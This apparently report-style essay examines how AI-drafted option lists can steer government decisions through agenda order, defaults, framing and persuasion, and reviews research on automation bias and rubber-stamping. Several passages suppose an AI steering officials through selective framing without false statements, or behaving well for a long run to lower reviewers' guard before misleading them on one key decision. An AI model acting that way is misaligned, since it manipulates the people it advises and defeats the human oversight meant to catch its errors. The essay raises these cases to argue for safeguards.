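When a committee votes several times, the drafter can also steer the choice through the order of the votes. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a decision has two or more dimensions, such as cost and speed, whoever controls the order of votes can almost always lead a majority from any starting point to any other, provided members vote for the proposal they prefer at each step. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the final outcome can be one that every member likes less than another available outcome.

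Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give a small example that shows how. Put into the terms of the antibiotic shortage, three ministers rank four plans:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Ration | Borrow | Convert | Import |
| Minister 2 | Convert | Import | Ration | Borrow |
| Minister 3 | Import | Ration | Borrow | Convert |

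Rationing is the current policy, and the drafter wants to borrow from the neighbouring country. The drafter first proposes importing, which beats rationing by two votes to one. The drafter then proposes converting a domestic factory, which beats importing by two to one, and finally borrowing, which beats converting by two to one. The ministers have moved from rationing to borrowing by three majority votes, even though all three of them prefer rationing.

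Earlier theory suggested that ministers who think ahead are mostly safe from this, as long as the drafter has to fix the order in advance. Ali and colleagues show that the protection disappears if the drafter can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. At the first vote, ministers who reason through the remaining rounds can work out that approving imports will end in borrowing, while rejecting them will leave two rounds, which end in converting. Two of the three prefer borrowing to converting, so they approve imports, knowing that borrowing will follow.

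Real chairs seldom have this much control. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that such control requires a drafter who knows everyone's preferences and members who will switch for tiny gains, and that moving a group far from its centre usually takes an impractically long series of votes. They also note that British- and American-style parliaments normally vote on the status quo last. Under that rule, borrowing would face rationing in the final vote and lose three to nil.

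An AI could loosen some of these limits. A mediator that has privately interviewed every member, as in Forethought's "fast facilitation", knows their preferences fairly well, and a computer can search through sequences of votes too long for any chair to have the patience to design. Voting on the current policy last would still work as a safeguard, and it takes almost no effort.

Plott and Levine (1978) belonged to a flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft in one meeting, and they had the chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had already cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, they concluded that within some range of circumstances the agenda alone appears to be enough to control what a group decides, though they could not say how wide that range is.

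### Defaults, middle options and wording

The drafter also chooses what happens if nobody acts. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people were non-donors by default and could opt in, 42% ended up as donors. When they were donors by default and could opt out, 82% did, close to the 79% among people who had to choose without a default. An AI system that carries out its top option at midnight unless the minister objects would also be setting a default, and a busy minister may not read the list in time.

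The options at the extremes of a list also affect the choice. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the researchers added a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera, which had become the middle option. A drafter who wants an expensive policy can therefore make it more likely to be chosen by adding a far more expensive one. The scoring rule that never put the balanced plan first worked against middle options, but a drafter who knows this research can just as easily favour them.

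In the best-known experiment on wording, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by how the same options are described. A 2014 replication project with more than 6,000 participants found an effect about half the original size, still large enough to change many votes.

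### Opinions after reading and writing with AI

These experiments used fixed text written by researchers, whereas AI text can respond to the reader. Early evidence of its influence came from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and their answers in a later survey shifted the same way.

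A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, tested whether warnings help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an AI suggested phrases that favoured the tests. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared in the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their views moved less.

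The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified crops and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand, and those opinions again shifted towards the AI's position. Telling participants that the suggestions were biased, whether beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Most of those who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced.

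Perhaps the most useful finding for an institution is that the fixed list had a weaker effect. An official who reads a finished brief may be steered less than one who writes the brief with the AI, although co-writing looks like the more active and responsible way to work.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring real decisions than studies of attitudes do. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as mayor and divide leftover city money among four services. The participants made a first division, discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and then made a final one. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when people talked to a chatbot with the opposite politics.

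| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In a city with $100 million to divide, a conversation of about five messages with a biased chatbot would have moved up to $6.6 million from one service. About 54% of people with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they changed their choices about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their choices a little less, though the evidence is weak because Fisher and colleagues could not assign knowledge at random.

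Fisher and colleagues also found that the biased chatbots used the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. Checking their answers for false statements could have missed this bias.

Warnings did make an AI less persuasive in a newer experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade them while staying truthful. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points (28% less) among people who had first read that ChatGPT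 was biased against their own party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician they would probably dislike. The warning also lowered the share who completely gave up the belief from 34% to 22%.

The most likely reason for the difference from the writing experiments is that these people knew the chatbot was arguing with them and had a partisan reason to argue back. They wrote more and resisted more. A milder warning that the model was biased, but in no particular direction, worked significantly less well than the partisan ones. Such warnings are a poor remedy for governments because even the strongest left most of the chatbot's influence in place, and they make people discount good advice along with bad. The chatbot whose influence they reduced had been instructed to be truthful and was defending the expert view.

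How persuasive an AI adviser is depends heavily on how its maker trains it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If a supplier trained its briefing tool to increase how often ministers accept the first option, the tool would probably also become more persuasive and less accurate, even if nobody intended manipulation.

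Some evidence is reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the option the user already leaned towards. But its advice made people's final decisions significantly more polarised in only one of the 30 tasks, about what chance alone would produce, and less polarised in ten. One-sided advice can still contain information that people lacked, and they used it. The chatbot flattered its users, so the results are weaker evidence about an adviser with an aim of its own.

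### What an aligned adviser would still have to choose

Aligned AI would remove the worst version of the problem, in which the adviser steers people towards its own aims, but some steering would remain. "200 people will live" and "400 people will die" can both be true of the same plan, and an honest adviser has to put one of them first. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot refused to take a side on most political test questions, yet it unexpectedly moved people of both parties to the left on topics that liberals usually support.

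The adviser's judgment can also depend on wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of a decision model named Jev on gain-and-loss problems like the one about the disease. Jev chose the certain option nearly every time in both wordings, but the probabilities it assigned to the options changed greatly with the wording. A minister who saw only the recommendation would not see this effect, but on a scored list the gap between first and second place would depend on how the question was phrased.

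In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI agents identical election figures labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. The agents' analysis shifted with the label, toward the model's prior beliefs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a sensible analyst would also use what they know about a country. But someone who asked for an analysis of the figures would not know how much of the answer came from the figures.

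A model's moral outlook can influence its users in the same way. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot instructed to reason from fixed moral duties strengthened that way of thinking in its users, and that this shift was associated with lower support for legalising euthanasia and for abortion rights. The experimenters chose the chatbot's outlook deliberately, but a supplier that trains a model to be ethical also has to give it some moral outlook, which may differ from that of a parliament's voters.

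The judgment can also happen before any list exists. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems first help define what a decision is about, as when a person's need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. By the time anyone compares options, some possible futures no longer look like options, and describing the remaining ones honestly would not bring them back.

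Alignment also leaves open whose intentions the AI serves. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treats a politician as the principal and the model as an agent who knows more than the principal and may have different incentives. That fits a minister whose own AI misleads them. Parliament faces a different problem, because the ministry's AI does not work for parliament, and aligning it better with the minister would make the problem worse. An AI perfectly loyal to a minister who wants 100 would wait for the fall-back to drop, offer three options at 80 or above, and describe the status quo in terms of deaths and its favourite in terms of lives saved, all without writing a false sentence.

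This imbalance is partly an old one, since ministries have always had more staff than backbenchers. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, cite research showing that the American state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and lobbyists. They think technology companies or legislators using AI could manipulate the laws it writes, but that the risks are not dramatically different from today's. They also expect AI to act like several extra staff for a legislator who has no budget to hire any. This is the best argument for giving AI to parliaments as well as ministries, because a weak legislature with its own drafter is harder to steer than one that depends on the executive's.

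### Rival drafters and a second AI

The political scientist Alexander George proposed in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) that a president should hear competing advisers argue for different policies, instead of receiving one agreed recommendation. The setter model shows why this could work. Suppose the fall-back is 20 and the first drafter offers 80. A rival who wants low spending can propose 21, which the median member slightly prefers. The first drafter then has to drop to 78, and if both keep revising, they end at 50, the median member's preferred level.

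Rival drafters have a reason to undercut each other only if they want different things. If both want 100, the committee gets two proposals at 80. The result would probably be similar if the committee asked the same model for a second list, or asked two ministries that rely on that model.

George set three conditions that many governments would not have met in 1972. The rivals need comparable information, skill and influence, the president or somebody close has to supervise the contest, and there must be time for real argument. AI helps with the first condition by making it easy to give each side good analysis. It does less for the other two. If four advocates each submit ten pages, the president has forty pages to read. A supervisor also still has to notice when one side has dropped out because its department head is on bad terms with the White House.

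A cheaper version uses a second AI from another supplier to check the first. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows that the client may do this. Suppose a committee member gives equal weight to their own estimate of 50, the second AI's answer of 50, and the ministry's recommendation. The ministry wants the member to end up at 60.

| Does the member ask the second AI? | What the ministry recommends | Where the member ends up |
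|---|---|---|
| Never | 70 | 60 |
| Always | 80 | 60 |
| Half the time, and the ministry cannot tell when | 73 | 58 after asking, 62 otherwise |

If the ministry knows that the member will ask for a second opinion and can predict it, asking changes nothing, because the ministry exaggerates enough to cancel it. Even when the ministry has to guess whether the member will ask, it misses its target by only about two points. The model assumes that the member takes each recommendation at face value, though someone who saw 80 beside 50 might well become suspicious. However, the model's weights are fairly realistic. In Liu and Sinchaisri's online forecasting game with 69 people, players advised by two AIs kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

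The protection comes mostly from how hard the AI's answers are to predict. A ministry can find out what any company's public chatbot will answer by asking it. Predicting the answers is harder if the committee gives its AI questions the ministry has not seen and information of its own, such as letters from hospitals in members' districts.

The second AI should also work from the facts and not from the first AI's list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shoppers. When two products had the same price and rating, presentation order significantly affected the choices of 13 models, usually in favour of the product they saw second. Short sales messages shifted the choices of 14 models by between 10 and 60 percentage points on average. Current models may do better, which is easy to check by shuffling the list, removing the adjectives, and asking again. If the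 ranking changes, it was not based on the facts alone.

The drafter can also print both wordings side by side for human readers, so that a minister sees 200 saved and 400 dead in the same row. This shows that the two descriptions match, but the minister may still dwell on one of them. A department that wants to know how much its wording matters can give each version to a different group of officials before the decision. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the same programme, a gap that would show up even with a few dozen readers. An AI can draft the second version in a minute or two, so the test mostly takes up the readers' time.

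### Sending the list back

Every committee should be able to reject the whole list and ask for a better one. When a new draft took two months, few had time to. If AI can produce a new list by the next morning, the committee in the antibiotic shortage could reject several and still decide well before the six weeks run out.

A fixed deadline undermines the committee's power to get a better proposal by rejecting the current one. Suppose the committee can reject proposals until the last day, when the fall-back is still 20. Everybody knows the drafter can get 80 on that day, so the drafter has no reason to propose less earlier. Rejection helps if the drafter also loses by waiting, if somebody else may write the next list, or if there is no final day.

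Deadlines help a drafter even more if the drafter can build on each vote, as in the ministers' move from rationing to borrowing. Ali and colleagues find that with enough rounds before a known end, and with several issues or side payments to combine, the drafter gets their favourite outcome however carefully the members vote. Three rounds are enough when a majority can pass a proposal and the drafter can include transfers, such as money for particular districts. In earlier models without a final round, endless reconsideration severely constrains the drafter. A drafter therefore does best with a moderate number of rounds, more than one but with a definite end, and gains from "inventing excuses" to set a deadline.

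Fast AI drafting could make this worse. If a legislature has time for only one vote before the budget year ends, the chair can shift the outcome only once. If new text takes minutes instead of weeks, the chair may fit in three or four votes, each on a small improvement for some majority. The committee's easiest defence is to let members other than the drafter decide how many rounds there will be and whether a deadline is real.

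## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. An AI's brief can steer the reader even when every sentence in it is true, and its recommendation can also be wrong. When AI prepares decisions and people make the final choice, that choice is a safeguard only if they catch bad recommendations reasonably often.

### Two errors, and what automation bias is not

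Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the health ministry might order a substitute antibiotic that its AI recommended but that does not work against one of the infections. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, nobody might ring a hospital group that has stopped reporting its stocks because the AI did not flag the gap. Omissions are harder to guard against because the brief contains no statement for the reader to question.

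An official can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose an official answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 26, and the AI will be right in 18 of those and the official in 8. An official who cannot check any further should defer to the AI every time, which will raise the number of right answers from 80 to 90. This is sensible even though the official will give up a right answer for a wrong one eight times. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, always deferring would lower the official's score from 80 to 70 and would be automation bias.

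Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject an automated recommendation that is more reliable than their own judgment. Military history has examples of both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification failed. Three people died, partly because crews habitually left the system on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a case of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own reading instead and shot the airliner down.

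An official who accepts the AI's advice because a standing order requires it may appear to have automation bias, but has not misjudged anything. Kahn and colleagues trace such errors to the senior people who wrote the order, so rewriting the order would help where training the official would not.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees advice, and may then revise the answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and decides whether the advice is right or wrong. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the person can accept or reject it.

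| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use |

The over-reliance rate is the share of people in the top row who switch, and the aversion rate is the share in the bottom row who do not. An experiment needs to measure both, because someone who never changes an answer has an over-reliance rate of 0% and an aversion rate of 100%.

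Many experiments give some people advice from an AI and others the same advice from a human expert. If both groups defer to it equally often, they are too trusting of advice in general, and replacing the AI with a human adviser would not help.

The method does not measure omission errors. To do that, an experimenter would have to include a real problem that the system fails to flag, then compare how many people find it using the system and how many find it without.

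### Aircraft, adults and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In eight of the nine experimental conditions, a human analyst or an AI then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

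In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer 23% of the time. The share who switched on the AI's advice rose and then fell with knowledge and experience of AI. Their model estimates it at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They argue that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge overrate it, and experts know when to doubt it.

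The upper end of that curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The experiment also counted every change of answer, including changes that fixed a mistake, so the curve describes reliance more than bias.

People switched their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

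Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the AI's advice against a picture guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. Among only the easier rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

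The other half of the result, on rejected advice, is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. But the rejection totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it therefore appears to count as rejecting good advice. Only about half the rounds had right advice, so the highest possible rejection rate was about 50%.

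If the cadets were right as often in these rounds as in practice (77% of the time), they got right advice after a wrong first answer in about 60 rounds, and kept the wrong answer in about half of them. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they switched about one time in ten. By these rough estimates, aversion is still the more common mistake among cadets, though most of the people in the 44% had nothing to correct.

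The comparison between the two groups also has limits. Fewer than half of the cadets Kahn and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier, in 2022, before ChatGPT was familiar. Military training was not randomly assigned, so the cadets may have differed from the public before it. The cadets did respond more than the public to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public.

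### Officials, judges and doctors

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied a decision much closer to ordinary government. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. A second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, also found no automation bias. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect was the same for the algorithm and the expert.

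An average can hide this selective adherence. An office could follow its AI at a sensible overall rate and still accept wrong recommendations that fit its prejudices while checking the rest. *Just like I thought* reports a similar habit among Dutch police officers who tested a mock system for predicting where crime will occur. They followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This makes officers a useful check on a faulty system, but a fair system would do little to correct a biased officer.

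In the largest field experiment so far, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, from 118 courts with 2.26 million pending cases, into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant for legal research and drafting, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. "We do find an increase in cases resolved," Mehmood said in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), and the researchers found no matching fall in the quality of decisions.

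This supports the claim that AI can speed up an institution's ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the judges used the tool to find law and write text, and nobody planted wrong recommendations to test whether the judges would accept them. The average could also have stayed the same because a few avoided mistakes offset a few new ones.

In a 2025 trial, 44 Pakistani physicians with 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3%, while the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the gap came entirely from the three flawed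 cases, it was about 28 points on those. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, although they were free to ignore it. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed help was worse than none.

In a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correct advice helped them a great deal.

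*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

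### Why the results disagree

| Who | Task | When they saw the advice | What wrong advice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Identify aircraft | After answering | They followed it in 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Young adults who had been to university | Identify aircraft | After answering | They followed it in 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Diagnose written cases | Whenever they chose to | Scores fell 14 points over six cases, three of them flawed |
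| Radiologists | Rate mammograms | Along with the image | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |

The timing of the advice probably explains part of the difference. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, while the radiologists did not, and people tend to stick with an answer they have given. The standard method of measuring automation bias also asks for an answer first, which is one of the remedies for the bias. Its results therefore probably understate the bias in an office where the recommendation arrives first, as it does with a pre-evaluated option set.

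People also defer more as advice gets harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A cadet could compare a wing shape with a guide in a few seconds, but judging whether a shadow on a mammogram is suspicious takes years to learn. Most of what a ministry's AI would recommend is harder to check than a wing shape.

The studies also measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people do not follow an algorithm more than they follow a human. The medical experiments tested whether people follow bad advice at all, and found that they do. Both findings can be true, and the second question is more practical for a minister who has to rely on somebody's brief.

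People's experience of an adviser also affects how much they rely on it. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, summarise earlier research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but preferred it to human advice when they had no record of its performance. In one of their own experiments, 107 people set prices over ten rounds, and the lowest price in each group won. Advice to charge too much raised prices at first, but the effect faded as people saw themselves lose. A ministry rarely gets such quick, clear feedback. It learns whether a drug policy worked months later, if at all, and by then many other things have changed.

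### Better AI and less watchful people

Research suggests that people become less watchful as AI improves, even though there is less wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

An official who reads five AI briefs a week will meet a serious error about every twenty weeks if one brief in a hundred contains one, and about every four years if one in a thousand does. Few people stay alert for that long, and the official gets almost no practice in recognising errors.

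Whether the institution ends up with more mistakes depends on the AI's error rate, e, and the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, m. Errors get through at a rate of e × m.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 95% | 9.5 |

These figures are invented, but they show when the paradox occurs. If the reviewer stops paying attention, halving the AI's error rate lets slightly more errors through. Cutting it tenfold lets far fewer through, even though the reviewer now catches almost nothing. Since m cannot exceed 100%, a reviewer who starts by missing 40% of errors can get at most 2.5 times worse, so cutting the AI's error rate by more than that factor always reduces the errors that get through.

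An excellent AI with an inattentive reviewer can make fewer errors than a mediocre AI with a careful one, but some errors matter more than others. An AI tends to fail in unusual situations, which often have the highest stakes. An AI with aims of its own could also give good advice 999 times and bad advice on the one decision it cared about. The case for AI-drafted options assumes that the AI is aligned, and human review is the safeguard if it isn't. A long run of good advice would weaken that safeguard by making reviewers less careful just as everyone had come to trust the system.

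### Deciding in a hurry

The proposal is meant for when institutions are short of time, but time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research with this finding. The same research found that social accountability reduces over-reliance, which matters for elected officials and judges who have to defend their decisions in public.

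Horowitz and Kahn's data loosely support this. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer to follow AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which gave people a good reason to rely on the AI, so the effect of time pressure alone can't be isolated. The time limits were seven or ten seconds, whereas a minister normally has at least a day.

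In a ministry, the risk of automation bias depends on how much time an official has for each recommendation compared with how long it takes to check one. Deadlines reduce the time available, and so does faster drafting, even without an emergency. An official who has to clear thirty AI drafts a week instead of ten has a third of the time for each. AI drafting tools meant to relieve time pressure can therefore add to it and make automation bias more likely.

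People under pressure do not always defer to the machine. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide and trusted their own wrong reading over the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. An emergency both raises the stakes and shortens the time, and no experiment with officials has tested which has the stronger effect on their reliance on the machine.

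### Overruling good advice

Rejecting good advice also does harm, but the harm is less visible because people rarely investigate cases where someone ignored a correct recommendation. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 residents and attending physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model.

 residents being doctors still in specialist training and attending physicians those who have finished it. The doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They took 519 seconds per case instead of 565, which was also within chance. The model on its own scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it.

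The doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. This is probably due in part to reluctance to take its advice, and clumsy use may also have contributed, since a doctor who asks a narrow question gets a narrow answer. Written cases also suit a model better than a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. Still, on these figures, a hospital that cared only about the score would have done best to let the model decide. This is the strongest practical argument for decision handoff, and it gets stronger as models improve.

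People can also keep following advice after the evidence contradicts it. DHInsights described a study published in July 2026 in which an AI wrongly classified patients with a fictitious disease as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The treatment then worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors still leaned towards the AI's view. An institution can therefore have staff who ignore good advice in one case and keep following bad advice in another. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing one problem does not automatically reduce the other.

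### Remedies and what they cost in time

The most direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that force people to think first, including one that asks for an answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes as long as deciding without help. If every crew in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment had to write its own plan before seeing the software's, nearly all of the time saved would disappear. In the antibiotic shortage the delay is small, because officials can write down their preferred course on Monday afternoon while the AI is still working, and stocks last six weeks. The procedure suits a few important decisions, but an official who spent half an hour forming a view on each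 of forty recommendations a week would need twenty hours.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects people against a bad AI, but it also makes it harder for a good one to correct their prejudices. People who have committed to an answer defend it, as the cadets seem to have done, and the Dutch police officers accepted advice mainly when it agreed with them.

The evidence that explanations reduce automation bias is poor, although they seem like an easier remedy because the AI can attach its reasons to every recommendation. They had no effect on the police officers' trust, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. A fluent reason is easy to accept, and reading it can feel like checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that worked best made people verify the advice for themselves, so an explanation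 probably helps most when it points to something a person can look up, such as a line in the stock records.

Training has mixed results. The cadets, who study decision-making and AI as part of their course, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, but errors still misled them. Training can also increase reliance. The Pakistani judges were more likely to adopt JudgeGPT when they had learned how to use it, which was the purpose of their training, but learning to use a tool is different from learning to spot its errors. Because training takes place before an emergency, it delays decisions less than the other remedies do.

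The last remedy is to remove the recommendation, so that the AI gathers the evidence for and against each option and people do the ranking. Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. People decided more accurately and over-relied on the AI less than they did with a recommendation, though they also missed slightly more good advice. The AI still chooses which evidence to show, so the framing problem remains, but it no longer ranks one option first for a tired minister to accept.

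Giving people evidence without a recommendation saves the most time when gathering the evidence is the slow part of the work. For work like that of the Project Maven analysts, who spent nearly all their time gathering data, it would save almost as much time as also giving them a recommendation, and it would leave people the small part that involves judgment. It would save far less time for work like DASH 3, where building the plan is the slow part.

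## Genuine approval and rubber-stamping

An institution that keeps using AI recommendations because they save time needs to know whether the person approving them contributes anything. Rubber-stamping is formal approval that the approver would have given regardless of the recommendation's merits. Detecting it requires asking what the approver would have done in a case that usually did not happen. A health minister who signs a good order to import an antibiotic has genuinely approved it only if the minister would have stopped a bad one.

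An official can rubber-stamp a recommendation without having automation bias. They may see the flaw and sign anyway, because the deadline is in an hour or because objecting is bad for their career. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quotes Wagner and colleagues, who attribute rubber-stamping to a lack of "time, context or skills". Lack of authority is another cause.

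The same person's approval can also be a real check on some errors and a rubber stamp for others. A minister might well stop an order to buy from a supplier the newspapers have been attacking, but miss that another order leaves out three rural hospitals.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The usual evidence about human review is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer and a careless one each override 20, so both have an override rate of 2%. The careless reviewer picks the 20 at random, so on average only one of them is wrong, and the other 19 overrides replace right decisions with wrong ones.

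| Who reviews | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful reviewer | 18 | 2 | 34 |
| Careless reviewer | about 1 | about 19 | about 68 |

A careless reviewer does more harm than no reviewer. A low rate of overturned decisions does not prove rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer would also overturn only 2% if the AI made 20 errors in 1,000 decisions.

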